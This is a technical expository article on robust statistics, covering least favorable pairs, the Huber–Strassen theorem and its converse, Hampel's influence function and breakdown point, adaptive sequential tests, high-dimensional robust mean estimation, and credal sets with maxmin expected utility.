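The least favorable distribution changes with the weight, so no pair satisfies the theorem's conclusion. A minimax test for one throw still exists, since rejecting the null when the first coin shows heads is minimax for all three weights. But the analyst can't take the pair for one weight and multiply its likelihood ratios over many throws. At t = 1, the ratios are 1.67 for two heads, 1 for one head and 0.33 for none. Suppose a test rejects the null when the product over 100 throws exceeds 0.9. If the throws come from (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), the test wrongly rejects in fewer than 1% of samples. If the coins always differ, every ratio is 1 and the test always wrongly rejects.

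Augustin calls such pairs locally least favorable, because each is least favorable at only one significance level. He proves that a continuity condition, without two-alternation, is enough for such a pair to exist at every level. Nobody had proved a product rule for these pairs when he wrote, so a larger sample seemed to require solving a new and larger problem.

### The converse and how people misread it

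Huber and Strassen also proved a converse for finite spaces, and Lembcke (1988) extended it to Polish spaces in *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests*. Let M be a weakly compact set of distributions. Suppose that for every distribution P₁ there is a member Q₀ of M, with a version of the ratio p₁/q₀, such that the Neyman–Pearson tests based on that ratio are minimax between M and P₁ at every level. Then the upper probability of M is a two-alternating capacity, and M contains every distribution whose probabilities never exceed it.

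A set whose upper probability is not two-alternating must lack a least favorable pair for some alternative, but it may still have one for the alternative that interests the analyst. The linked coins show this too. Suppose they remain the null and the alternative is P₁ = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), where the first coin shows heads with probability 0.7 and the second is fair and independent of it. With Q₀ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the likelihood ratio P₁/Q₀ is 1.4 for heads on the first coin and 0.6 for tails. Every null distribution gives heads on the first coin probability ½, so Q₀ and P₁ are a least favorable pair for every level and sample size.

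Augustin argues that statisticians misread the converse as ruling out all other sets and therefore worked only with two-alternating ones. He thinks this restriction leaves out too many useful models, and he cites the statistician Peter Walley, who found no argument from rationality for the two-alternating property "beyond its computational convenience".

A large class of exceptions comes from families with a monotone likelihood ratio, where larger readings always favor larger values of the parameter. One example is the null from the previous section, which allows any normal mean from −0.5 to 0.5. The set of distributions spanned by such an interval of means is generally not two-alternating. Yet a mean of 0.5 is still least favorable against a mean of 1, because it makes a reading above any threshold more likely than any other mean in the null does.

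Saha and Ramdas allow for contamination of such hypotheses by clipping the pair's ratio. In the example with ε = 0.05, clipping limits each reading's factor to between 0.68 and 1.46. Augustin's *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs* (1999), a longer version of his paper, proves that for Rieder's neighborhoods with both parameters positive, reducing the sets to their pair in this way works whenever the uncontaminated hypotheses have such a pair. For other distortions, he needs further conditions.

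### Contamination that escapes to infinity

The theorem's continuity condition fails in the most familiar case, contamination neighborhoods on the real line. The closed sets [n, ∞) shrink to the empty set as n grows, and v(∅) = 0. But the upper probability of each set is at least ε, since H can put all its mass above n. Bednarski pointed out in 1981 that the 1973 theorem therefore did not directly cover contamination or total-variation neighborhoods on the line. Huber's explicit solutions covered them but gave no general argument.

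The problem does not arise on a compact space, such as a closed bounded interval. If a decreasing sequence of closed sets in such a space has an empty intersection, one of the sets must be empty, so contamination cannot place mass in every set of the sequence.

Rieder handled the real line in 1977 by finding the ratio statistic and the pair directly for his two-parameter neighborhood. Bednarski instead derived them from the 1973 theorem for a class of upper probabilities f(P(A)). He replaced f near zero with a straight line through the origin, which makes the upper probabilities of shrinking sets go to zero, and showed that the best rejection regions stay the same. The argument relies on f reaching 1 before P(A) does. If a rejection region is very improbable under one nominal model, its complement is so probable under the other that the worst-case probability of a miss is 1, and the region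 is no better than never rejecting. Total variation has this property, but pure contamination does not, so Bednarski's method does not cover it.

Buja covered both cases in 1986 by using the fact that testing depends on which events have probabilities, not on which points lie close together. A theorem of Kuratowski allows one to relabel the points of any Polish space so that it becomes compact while the measurable events stay the same. For example, one can squeeze the real line into the interval between 0 and 1 and then shift a sequence of points to make room for the two endpoints. Under the new labels, contamination satisfies the continuity condition, so the Huber–Strassen theorem gives a least favorable pair. This pair remains least favorable under the original labels.

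Buja thought a proof without topological assumptions should exist, since the definition of these capacities involves none. A referee doubted it, because other results in probability, such as the existence of conditional distributions, need them.

### The least informative pair

Bednarski (1982), in *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities*, reinterpreted the theorem in terms of how informative experiments are. A binary experiment is a pair of distributions, one of which generates the data, and the analyst wants to know which. One experiment is less informative than another if an analyst could imitate its results by adding random noise to the other's. Many pairs of experiments cannot be compared this way, because each is better for some decisions. Bednarski proved that two sets generated by two-alternating capacities always contain a least informative experiment, and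 that the existence of such experiments characterizes these capacities.

The proof sketched above already contains the main reason. For any P₀ and P₁ in the two sets, the smallest weighted error is

Σ min{t·p₀(x), p₁(x)} = min over A of [t·P₀(A) + P₁(Aᶜ)].

This is at most the minimum of t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ), and the pair Q₀, Q₁ attains that minimum for every t, so no other pair is harder to tell apart, whatever the weight. Fauß and Zoubir (2015), in *Old Bands, New Tracks*, propose this as a simpler criterion for finding the pair. They apply it to density bands, which require each hypothesis's density to lie between two given curves, and reduce the problem to finding two numbers by iteration.

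The pair also minimizes every f-divergence at once. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions as Σ q₀(x)·f(q₁(x)/q₀(x)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give the total-variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the chi-square divergence. One can build any convex function of u from functions of the form −min{t, u}, apart from linear terms that do not affect the comparison, so a pair that is closest for every t is closest for every f.

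| Divergence of alternative from null | Nominal models | Least favorable pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0.235 |
| Kullback–Leibler (nats) | 0.497 | 0.114 |
| Chi-square | 10.05 | 0.231 |

These figures are for the three-outcome example, and no pair in the two contamination neighborhoods has a smaller value in any row. If one hypothesis is the uniform distribution on a finite set, minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence maximizes entropy. Bronevich noted that known algorithms for finding the maximum-entropy distribution in such a set of distributions already work by recovering this likelihood ratio, although nobody had recognized the connection.

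It is not enough to minimize a convenient subfamily of divergences. Error rates in very large samples depend on the Chernoff functionals Σ q₀(x)^(1−u)·q₁(x)^u for u between 0 and 1, which are larger when the distributions are harder to separate. Gül (2026), in *A Structural Separation Between Chernoff and Convex-Order Optimality in Robust Testing*, constructs a null with a single distribution and an alternative consisting of the mixtures of two distributions on three outcomes:

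- null: (0.402, 0.479, 0.119);
- ends of the alternative: (0.076, 0.673, 0.252) and (0.073, 0.688, 0.239).

The first end maximizes every Chernoff functional, but the second end has a smaller f-divergence from the null for f(x) = max{x − 1.434, 0}. Therefore, no single pair is least favorable at every sample size. The upper probability is two-alternating, as is every upper probability on three outcomes, but the theorem's third condition fails because the set of mixtures omits distributions such as (0.073, 0.675, 0.252) that satisfy all its bounds on the probabilities of events.

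The theorem is hard to extend to more than two hypotheses. According to *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026), no choice of distributions minimizes all the corresponding measures of difference at once, so the least favorable distributions depend on the costs of the errors. Sequential tests have a similar difficulty when the aim is to limit the expected number of observations. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) shows that the least favorable distributions then depend on the data so far, because they prolong the test by pushing the evidence away from whichever threshold is closer.

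### Moment and Wasserstein sets

Analysts often know an average rather than limits on the probabilities of events. Suppose readings lie between 0 and 1, the null requires a mean of at most 0.1, and the alternative requires a mean of at least 0.9. By Markov's inequality, the null's upper probability for a reading of c or more is 0.1/c when c is above 0.1. This upper probability is two-alternating, but the theorem also requires the null to contain every distribution that respects all its limits. The null does not, because some of these distributions have a mean as high as 0.33.

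An analyst who applied the theorem anyway would guard against more distributions than necessary. For the enlarged hypotheses, the minimax test with equally weighted errors rejects the null when the reading is above ½, and each error has a worst-case probability of 0.2. For the original hypotheses, a randomized test that rejects with probability x when the reading is x halves both worst-case errors. Its probability of rejecting equals the mean of the reading, so each error has probability at most 0.1. No test has a smaller worst-case total, since the null could be a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.1 and the alternative a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) uses the same test to show that a minimax test can exist where general theorems do not guarantee one, and describes two-alternation as a useful condition that is sufficient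 but not necessary for testability.

The null in this example is also a Wasserstein set. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. When a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is moved entirely to the point 0, the average distance moved is its mean, so the null contains all distributions within Wasserstein distance 0.1 of the distribution that puts all its probability on 0.

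When the theorem does not apply, the usual approach is to choose weights for the two errors and compute a least favorable pair for those weights. On a finite space, a finite number of constraints on expectations defines a polytope of distributions, and Augustin's linear programs find the pair and the test. As a shortcut, he suggests solving the problem for the enlarged sets and checking whether the resulting pair lies in the original sets. If it does, it is least favorable for them too. In the example with means, the pair lies outside the original sets because the enlarged null's least favorable member has a mean of at least 0.17.

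*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) treats the case where the analyst has only a small training sample from each hypothesis. Contamination neighborhoods of the two samples are of little use here, because if no value occurs in both, every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, and the resulting least favorable pair gives no basis for judging a new reading that falls between the old ones. Wasserstein sets, by contrast, allow for new values near the observed ones.

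Xie and colleagues minimize the largest possible sum of the two error probabilities. They prove that some least favorable pair puts all its probability on the observed training points, so a search over infinitely many distributions becomes a finite convex program. Once the distances between the points are known, the size of the program does not depend on the number of coordinates in each reading. The program finds the two distributions closest in total variation, so its guarantee applies only when the two errors are weighted equally. Other weights require another calculation.

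## Is it right to guard against the whole neighborhood?

The minimax estimators and tests described so far suit an analyst who wants the best guarantee over a whole neighborhood. The case for wanting that guarantee has five premises:

1. Small departures from the model are real, and choosing a better model does not remove them.
2. A neighborhood around the nominal model is the right way to define a small departure.
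3. The worst case over the neighborhood is the right standard for comparing procedures.
4. The analyst can choose ε well enough.
5. The analyst can compute the resulting procedure.

All five face objections. They are strongest for estimating a single location, the problem Huber solved first, and weaker for tests and for data with many dimensions.

### Could a better model do the job?

Huber argues for insurance because tests of fit tend to miss departures from the model of order 1/√n or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects a model when the observed distribution function differs from the model's by more than about 1.36/√n at some point. In Tukey's mixture of narrow and wide errors, if 5% of the errors are three times as wide as the rest, the true distribution function is never more than 0.012 from the normal one. This gap exceeds the test's threshold only when n is above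 about 12,600. If only 0.2% of the errors are wide (ε = 0.002), which is already enough to reverse Fisher's ranking of the two measures of spread, n must be nearly eight million. A test aimed at the tails needs far fewer readings, but with so few wide errors, even a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Huber found the same pattern in the design of experiments. Suppose an analyst will fit a straight line to measurements taken at points x between −1 and 1. If the true relation is exactly linear, the best design takes half the measurements at −1 and half at 1. If the relation also has a slight curve, cx², spreading the measurements evenly gives a smaller average squared error as soon as c exceeds 0.37 of its standard error. When c equals one standard error, a 5% test for curvature detects it only 17% of the time, yet the even design has less than half the average squared error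 of the two-point design (3.0 against 7.3, in units of σ²/n). The two-point design also has no measurements in the middle that could reveal the curve.

The statistician George Box shared this worry but disagreed with Tukey about how to address it. The two argued in April 1978 at a workshop in North Carolina, whose proceedings Launer and Wilkinson (1979) edited as *Robustness in Statistics*. By Huber's account, Box said that he had invented the term "robustness" and could define it as he pleased. According to Kafadar's *John Tukey and Robustness*, the word does seem to have first appeared in a 1953 article by Box. Box thought robustness should come from choosing a proper model, but he did not elaborate on how to choose one. He objected to tampering with the data, as Tukey did when he trimmed extreme readings or replaced them with less extreme ones.

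Box argues that a Bayesian procedure is by definition optimal for the chosen prior and model, so any instability in its conclusions must come from the prior or the model. Huber accepts this but denies that building larger models ad hoc solves the problem. He knows of no reliable guidelines for selecting them, and the resulting procedures may be unstable too.

A model of one kind of bad error can fail when another kind occurs, as Tukey's own mixture shows. In that mixture, 5% of errors come from a normal distribution three times as wide as that of the rest. If an analyst uses it to estimate the center of the readings −1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1,000 by maximum likelihood, the estimate is 199.9, the same as the sample mean, whereas the Huber estimate is 0.25. All five readings are far from 199.9, and at such distances the wide component accounts for nearly all of the density. The model therefore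 behaves almost like a single normal distribution with a larger standard deviation, for which the maximum likelihood estimate is the mean. A model that estimates the width of the bad errors from the data would handle this sample well, but the analyst has to foresee the problem to choose it.

Huber's guideline is to pick the least informative model within the range of uncertainty. When estimating a location, maximum likelihood under that model gives the Huber estimator. The approach therefore gives Box a proper model and Tukey clipped readings, but selecting the model requires a neighborhood. It also gives Bayesians reasonable error bars. With a flat prior, ε = 0.05 and exactly normal errors, the posterior variance in large samples is about 1.19/n, which is between the estimator's actual variance of 1.05/n and its guaranteed maximum of 1.26/n under symmetric contamination.

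With enough data, an analyst can detect a fixed rate of contamination. Huber agrees that when samples are large and contamination is heavy, it may be better to model the bad readings than to apply a highly robust procedure blindly. Even then, the readings alone cannot always distinguish two normal means whose neighborhoods overlap, so a better model needs other information, such as how the instrument fails.

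### How should one measure a small departure?

In his 1968 thesis, Hampel proposed two measures of robustness that do not require a fixed ε. The influence function of an estimator T at a distribution F is

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)]/t as t → 0,

where Δₓ puts all its probability on the point x. It is the rate at which the estimate moves when a tiny fraction of the readings moves to x. For the mean it is x minus the mean, which has no bound. For the median of a standard normal distribution it is +1.25 or −1.25, depending on the side on which x lies.

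The breakdown point is the largest fraction of the readings that can be replaced with any values at all while the estimate stays within fixed bounds. It is 0 for the mean. For the median it is close to ½ in large samples, and no translation-invariant estimator does better. The *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces Huber's comparison with a bridge, in which the influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal load and the breakdown point is the load at which the bridge collapses.

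Multiplying ε by the largest value of the influence function gives a linear estimate of the worst bias. For the median, the estimate works well at small ε but fails as ε approaches the breakdown point.

| ε | Straight-line estimate | Actual worst bias of the median |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.431 |
| 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.967 |
| 0.50 | 0.627 | infinite |

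The *Short course on robust statistics* gives a rule of thumb that the straight line is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The median's breakdown point is ½, which puts these limits at ⅛ and ¼, and these rows fit the rule fairly well.

The great advantage of Hampel's approach is that it applies more widely than Huber's. Huber concedes that his minimax theory of estimation does not extend to parametric families more general than location and scale, whereas influence functions apply to most common estimators. They also reveal problems that a theory of estimating a single location does not cover. In linear regression, an observation's influence is the product of two factors, one for its distance from the fitted line and one for the position of its predictors. Clipping the distances bounds only the first factor, so one observation with extreme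 predictor values can still move the fit without limit. The remedy is to give such observations less weight.

Huber nevertheless considers the conceptual basis weak, because the influence function describes only what happens at ε = 0. He mentions counterexamples among the L-estimates, which are weighted averages of the ordered readings. One can build such an example by giving the reading at quantile s a weight proportional to s(1 − s), so that the middle counts most and the extremes almost nothing. At the normal distribution, this estimator's influence function never exceeds 1.69, close to the limit of 1.67 for the Huber estimator with k = 1.40. At ε = 0.05 the straight-line approximation therefore gives a bias of at most 0.085. If the bad 5% all lie at 1,000, however, the actual bias is about 7.3, and it grows without limit as they move further out. The estimator's breakdown point is zero.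 Huber advises checking at least the breakdown point of any procedure derived from the influence function.

He is equally critical of procedures that maximize the breakdown point. The least median of squares estimator for regression chooses the fit that minimizes the median squared residual. Its breakdown point approaches ½, but its error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Its computing time grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

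Huber gives an example in which a high breakdown point is a warning sign. Suppose there are four predictors, and the analyst takes equal numbers of measurements at the five corners of a simplex (the four-dimensional counterpart of a triangle). Corrupting half the measurements at a single corner is enough to ruin any estimate, so the breakdown point is about 10% at best. If the analyst moves the measurement points by arbitrarily small amounts, the breakdown point of least median of squares rises to nearly 50%. This happens because the method can override the measurements at each corner with a value extrapolated from the four distant corners. As a result, rounding errors in most of the measurements can upset the fit.

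A neighborhood with a stated ε avoids these failures because its guarantee covers every distribution up to that ε. But the guarantee is only as good as the nominal model at the neighborhood's center, and *Introduction to robust statistics* shows how much depends on that model. If the good readings are normal, the median's error is of order ε, but if the analyst knows only that their variance is at most σ², the lecture bounds a trimmed mean's error at order σ√ε.

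A small example shows why the error can be so much larger under the weaker assumption. Suppose the good readings are all 0, and contamination puts 1% of the data at 10. The result is indistinguishable from clean data in which 99% of the readings are 0 and 1% are genuinely 10. The two clean distributions have means of 0 and 0.1, and neither has a variance above 1, so any estimate must miss one of the means by at least 0.05. For normal data with standard deviation 1 and the same 1% contamination, the corresponding bound is 0.013. Hampel's example of incomes, where the large values are genuine, belongs to the harder case.

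### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A minimax test prepares for the alternative that is hardest to tell from the null. If the actual distribution is much easier to tell from the null, the test makes little use of the difference. Saha and Ramdas raise this objection to robust tests, including their own earlier ones, and construct a sequential test that adapts to whatever distribution produces the data. Their null hypothesis is the total-variation neighborhood of a distribution P on d outcomes, and their alternative is everything outside it. Before each reading, the test does the following:

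1. It estimates the probability of each outcome i as Uᵢ = (Nᵢ + 1)/(m + d), where m is the number of readings so far and Nᵢ is the number with outcome i.
2. If U lies outside the null, it solves Σ max{aPᵢ − Uᵢ, 0} = aε for a and Σ max{Uᵢ − bPᵢ, 0} = bε for b.
3. It sets the factor for outcome i to Uᵢ/Pᵢ, clipped to lie between a and b. If U lies inside the null, every factor is 1.

As in the earlier e-value tests, the analyst multiplies the factors for the outcomes that occur and rejects the null when the product reaches 1/α. The factor for outcome i is Uᵢ divided by that outcome's probability under the null distribution closest to U. Each factor is an e-value for the whole null even if U is a poor estimate, so the false-rejection rate never exceeds α.

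For a distribution S outside the null, let Γ(S) be the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence D(S, R) from S to any null distribution R. Saha and Ramdas prove that the expected number of readings before rejection is approximately

ln(1/α)/Γ(S),

with a relative error that vanishes as α tends to zero. No test with the same false-rejection rate that is certain to reject eventually under S can have a smaller expected number. In the limit, an analyst who did not know S in advance does as well as one who did.

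They simulated the test with four equally likely outcomes under P, ε = 0.05, α = 0.05 and data from S = (0.37, 0.08, 0.30, 0.25). They compared it with the minimax test against the neighborhood of (0.37, 0.13, 0.25, 0.25), which includes S, and with an oracle test that is given S.

| Test | Growth (nats per reading) | ln 20 divided by growth | Mean readings in simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimax | 0.0155 | 194 | 195.3 |
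| Adaptive | approaches 0.0590 | 51 | 98.1 |
| Oracle | 0.0590 | 51 | 52.7 |

The adaptive test takes half as many readings as the minimax test, but nearly twice as many as the formula predicts, because at α = 0.05 learning S still takes almost as many readings as gathering the evidence required for the test.

The adaptive test's advantage could disappear if the data came from the least favorable alternative, (0.32, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). There the minimax test gains only 0.0017 nats per reading and needs about 1,775 readings to reach 3.0 nats. Over that many readings, the theorem guarantees only that the adaptive test loses at most 20.7 nats to learning. The actual loss may be well below this limit, but the theorem does not rule out a much longer wait. An analyst who expects hard cases still has a reason to prefer the minimax test.

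A test that adapts to the alternative must still guard against every distribution in the null neighborhood. In the three-outcome example used for Huber's test, with total-variation neighborhoods and ε = 0.05, the minimax test gains 0.122 nats per reading when P₁ is exactly true. An oracle test designed for P₁ gains only 0.130 with the same protection against the null neighborhood, but 0.497 if the null is exact. Nearly all of the gap between 0.122 and 0.497 therefore comes from guarding against false rejections throughout the null neighborhood. An analyst who finds that loss too large has to justify a smaller ε or a different kind of neighborhood.

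The result is also limited to a finite number of outcomes and a total-variation null, although Saha and Ramdas state that the statistical arguments extend to ε-contamination. The formula assumes that S gives every outcome a positive probability. The test stops only when it rejects the null, so it never accepts the null.

For location estimation the objection matters less, because the protection costs so little when the errors are exactly normal.

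### How accurately must the analyst know ε?

An analyst rarely knows the contamination rate to better than a factor of two, but this hardly matters for estimating a location. If the true rate is 10%, a Huber estimator tuned for 5% has a worst asymptotic variance of 1.51, and the best possible value is 1.49. If the true rate is 1%, the figures are 1.09 and 1.07.

Testing can be far more sensitive. The reason is visible in the three-outcome example of Vallinayagam and colleagues that served earlier to compare neighborhoods. Its general form is

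p = (½ − 10η, ½ + 8η, 2η) and q = (½, ½, 0),

where η is a small positive number (0.0001 in the earlier figures). Total-variation contamination of size ε = η can give the third outcome probability η under both hypotheses, which cancels its evidence. If ε is slightly smaller, say η − δ, the probabilities are η + δ under p and η − δ under q, and a little of the evidence survives.

The required sample size is again of order 1/Σ(√p* − √q*)². The first two outcomes contribute about 64η² to the sum, and the third contributes about δ²/η. Because η is small, the third term can exceed the other two even when δ is a small fraction of η. The table gives the sample sizes for η = 0.0001.

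| ε | Outcome 3 under p* | Outcome 3 under q* | Sample size, up to a constant factor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 | 36,000 |
| 0.00008 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 | 210,000 |
| 0.00009 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 600,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1,600,000 |

Raising ε from 0.00009 to 0.0001 more than doubles the sample size. The effect grows as η shrinks. If δ = η^(1+t) for some t between 0 and ½, the sample size is of order 1/η^(1+2t) at ε = η − δ and of order 1/η² at ε = η, even though the relative difference between the two values of ε tends to zero. At η = 10⁻⁸, a 1% change in ε changes the sample size by a factor of more than 150. So no general method can turn a test robust to ε into one robust to 1.01ε while increasing the sample size by only a constant factor.

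The same example shows why a test tuned to too small an ε can fail completely. Suppose the analyst tunes the test to η − δ, but the true contamination is η. The test still counts every occurrence of the third outcome as evidence for p, although that outcome is now equally likely under both hypotheses. If δ is large enough, this false evidence outweighs the evidence from the other two outcomes, so the test almost always chooses p in large samples, even when the data come from the contaminated q. The formulas of Vallinayagam and colleagues imply that this happens once the analyst underestimates ε by about 27% at η = 0.0001, or by about 1.2% at η = 10⁻⁸.

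They also show that if ε is at most a ninth of Σ(√p − √q)², computed for the uncontaminated distributions, the required sample size stays within a constant factor of its uncontaminated value. In the example with η = 0.0001, this condition allows ε up to 0.000022. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart, it allows ε up to 0.026, which covers the lower part of Huber's usual range of gross-error rates. Raising ε by at most a small multiple of ε² also never changes the sample size by more than a constant factor.

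The instability matters mainly when contamination rates are very small and samples are very large. If ε is at most a quarter of the total-variation distance between p and q, the sample size lies, up to constants, between the reciprocal of that distance and the reciprocal of its square. At ε = 0.05 the distance is at least 0.2, so errors in ε within this range can change the sample size only by a factor of order 5. At ε = 0.0001 the factor can be of order 2,500. The exact value of ε therefore matters much more to an analyst looking for a rare but decisive event than to one comparing two common outcomes.

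### Can the analyst compute the procedure?

In one dimension, the Huber estimator and the clipped test take little computing. The adaptive test also takes little, because Saha and Ramdas's algorithm updates it after each reading in time proportional to log d, where d is the number of possible outcomes. Computation becomes difficult when each reading has many coordinates, as in a table with hundreds of measurements per patient.

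The simplest robust estimate of a mean with d coordinates takes the median of each coordinate separately. If each coordinate of a good reading has standard deviation 1 and the bad readings are far out in every coordinate at once, each median is off by about 1.25ε, and the estimate is about 1.25ε√d from the true mean. At ε = 0.05, that distance is about 0.66 with 100 coordinates and 6.6 with 10,000.

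The Tukey median avoids the factor √d. A point's depth is the smallest share of readings that lie beyond it in any direction, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. According to the *Short course on robust statistics*, its error for normal data is of order ε + √(d/n), which is the best possible up to constants. But computing it takes on the order of n^(d−1) steps, or about 10²⁷ for 1,000 readings with ten coordinates each.

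Spectral methods make the computation feasible at a small cost in accuracy. They use the fact that bad readings can't shift the mean far without also increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the readings moves the mean by a distance Δ, those readings must lie about Δ/ε away, and they raise the variance in that direction by about Δ²/ε. A shift of 0.66 at ε = 0.05 adds about 8.7 to a variance that should be 1. A filtering algorithm due to Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore repeats three steps:

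- Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the readings, and find the direction with the largest variance.
- If that variance is close to its expected value, stop and report the weighted mean.
- Otherwise, reduce the weight of each reading in proportion to its squared distance from the mean in that direction, so that the furthest reading drops out.

For normal data with known covariance, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε) and does not grow with d, if there are at least on the order of d log d readings. The factor √log(1/ε) is small in practice, about 1.7 at ε = 0.05. It arises because the most extreme 5% of good readings contribute much more than 5% of the variance, so the filter can't separate a modest excess in variance from ordinary variation.

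The kind of contamination matters more here than it did for sample sizes in testing. Vallinayagam and colleagues cite a 2017 result on estimating a high-dimensional normal mean, which says that the amount of data efficient algorithms need can differ by more than any polynomial factor between total variation and ε-contamination. The result applies to broad but restricted families of algorithms.

None of these high-dimensional methods is minimax in Huber's exact sense. Their guarantees hold only up to constant factors, and sometimes a logarithmic factor, so they are weaker than those of the one-dimensional theory. An analyst with hundreds of coordinates can still get protection that does not deteriorate with dimension, but cannot claim that no other procedure has a better worst case.

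### Huber's warnings about optimal robustness

In 2009, Huber warned that optimally robust procedures can fall into the same pitfalls as the classical ones they replaced. One is improving a single quality until the others suffer, as happens with regression estimators that maximize the breakdown point. He called this the "Souped-Up Car Syndrome", after a car tuned for speed until it becomes delicate and burns too much gas.

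He also warns about results that hold only in the limit. His example is Joseph Hodges's estimator for the mean θ of n normal readings with standard deviation 1. It equals the sample mean, unless that is closer to zero than n^(−1/4), in which case it equals half the sample mean. For every fixed θ other than zero, its large-sample variance equals that of the sample mean, and at θ = 0 it is only a quarter as large, so the estimator seems to be an improvement. But with 10,000 readings and θ = 0.1, its average squared error is about 15 times that of the sample mean. With a larger sample, the problem occurs at a smaller value of θ and is worse. The limit is misleading because θ is held fixed while n grows, whereas an analyst has a fixed n and does not know θ.

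The stopping-time formula for the adaptive test has a similar weakness, since it fixes the alternative S first and then lets α tend to zero. Saha and Ramdas deal with part of the problem by averaging the test's running product with that of a second test, designed for alternatives close to the null. With P, ε and d fixed, the combined test has an expected stopping time of at most a constant times

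[d + ln(1/α) + ln ln(e^e/Γ(S))]/Γ(S)

for every S with Γ(S) between 0 and 1. This bound holds for all such alternatives at once, though its constant may be large.

Huber still thought optimality results were important because they show what is achievable under ideal conditions and whether a procedure can be improved. But he considered optimal procedures "too dangerous to be used in untempered form" and knew of no clear-cut rules for tempering them, so the analyst has to compromise and rely on judgment. To anyone who insisted on a mathematical rule, he recommended minimizing Fisher information within a subjective range of uncertainty, and said this would often work well for both Bayesians and non-Bayesians.

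## Contamination neighborhoods as belief states, and choice under them

Huber offered his closing advice to Bayesians as well as non-Bayesians, and a Bayesian can read a contamination neighborhood as a description of belief. On this reading, an agent who cannot settle on a single distribution holds the whole set of mixtures (1 − ε)P + εH and has to use it to choose actions. Economists and statisticians developed rules for such choices in the 1980s and 1990s, partly without knowing of Huber's work. For Huber's set, the two best-known rules reduce to the same formula, which treats a large loss quite differently from how a robust estimator treats an outlier.

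### Credal sets and lower previsions

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that represents an agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* uses such sets as a general way to think about imprecise belief.

Peter Walley's theory, published as a book in 1991, defines the lower prevision of an uncertain payoff as the highest price at which an agent is willing to buy it, and the upper prevision as the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. Augustin describes the theory as an extension of Bruno de Finetti's work, in which the two prices are equal. Given a credal set, the lower prevision is the smallest expected payoff over the set, and the upper prevision is the largest.

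A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01 under the nominal model P has an expected payoff of 8.9. With ε = 0.05, the worst contamination always produces the loss, which gives a lower prevision of 0.95 × 8.9 − 0.05 × 100 ≈ 3.46. The best contamination always produces the gain, which gives an upper prevision of 0.95 × 8.9 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 8.96. The agent buys the bet for less than 3.46, sells it for more than 8.96, and need not trade at prices in between.

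Prices for all payoffs determine a closed convex set of probabilities, but lower probabilities of events may not. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) therefore takes these prices, called lower previsions, as basic and constructs upper and lower probabilities, expectations and conditional probabilities from them. The distinction does not matter for contamination neighborhoods, because Q belongs to the neighborhood exactly when Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A.

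Huber's set and a credal set can be mathematically identical but describe different things. Huber's ε is the rate at which some process produces readings that do not come from P. A clinic, for example, can estimate that rate by checking its records. In a credal set, ε describes the agent's lack of confidence in P, and P may concern an event that happens only once. The smallest expected payoff over Huber's set is a guaranteed lower bound on the true expected payoff if the true distribution lies in the set. Over a credal set, it is the value the agent places on the bet, and it guarantees nothing if the agent's beliefs are wrong.

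### Maxmin and Choquet expected utility

Both rules address a problem that Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the color of a ball drawn from an urn are usually indifferent between the colors within each urn, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability distribution supports these choices, because red and black in the second urn would both need a probability below ½.

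Maxmin expected utility picks the action whose lowest expected utility over a credal set is highest. For example, an agent can bet for or against drawing a black ball from either of two urns, and a winning bet pays $100. Half the balls in the first urn are black, and the agent thinks that the share in the second is anywhere from 30% to 70%. If utility is proportional to money, either bet on the first urn is worth $50 and either bet on the second is worth $30.

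Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived the rule from conditions on preferences. Their acts assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. The standard independence axiom requires that an agent who prefers f to g still prefers f after both are mixed with any third act h. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when h is constant, giving the same lottery in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, which requires that if the agent is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. Tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on in the second urn is such a mixture. It gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $30.

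These axioms, together with the usual assumptions of completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, hold exactly when the agent maximizes the lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probabilities. The preferences determine that set uniquely unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

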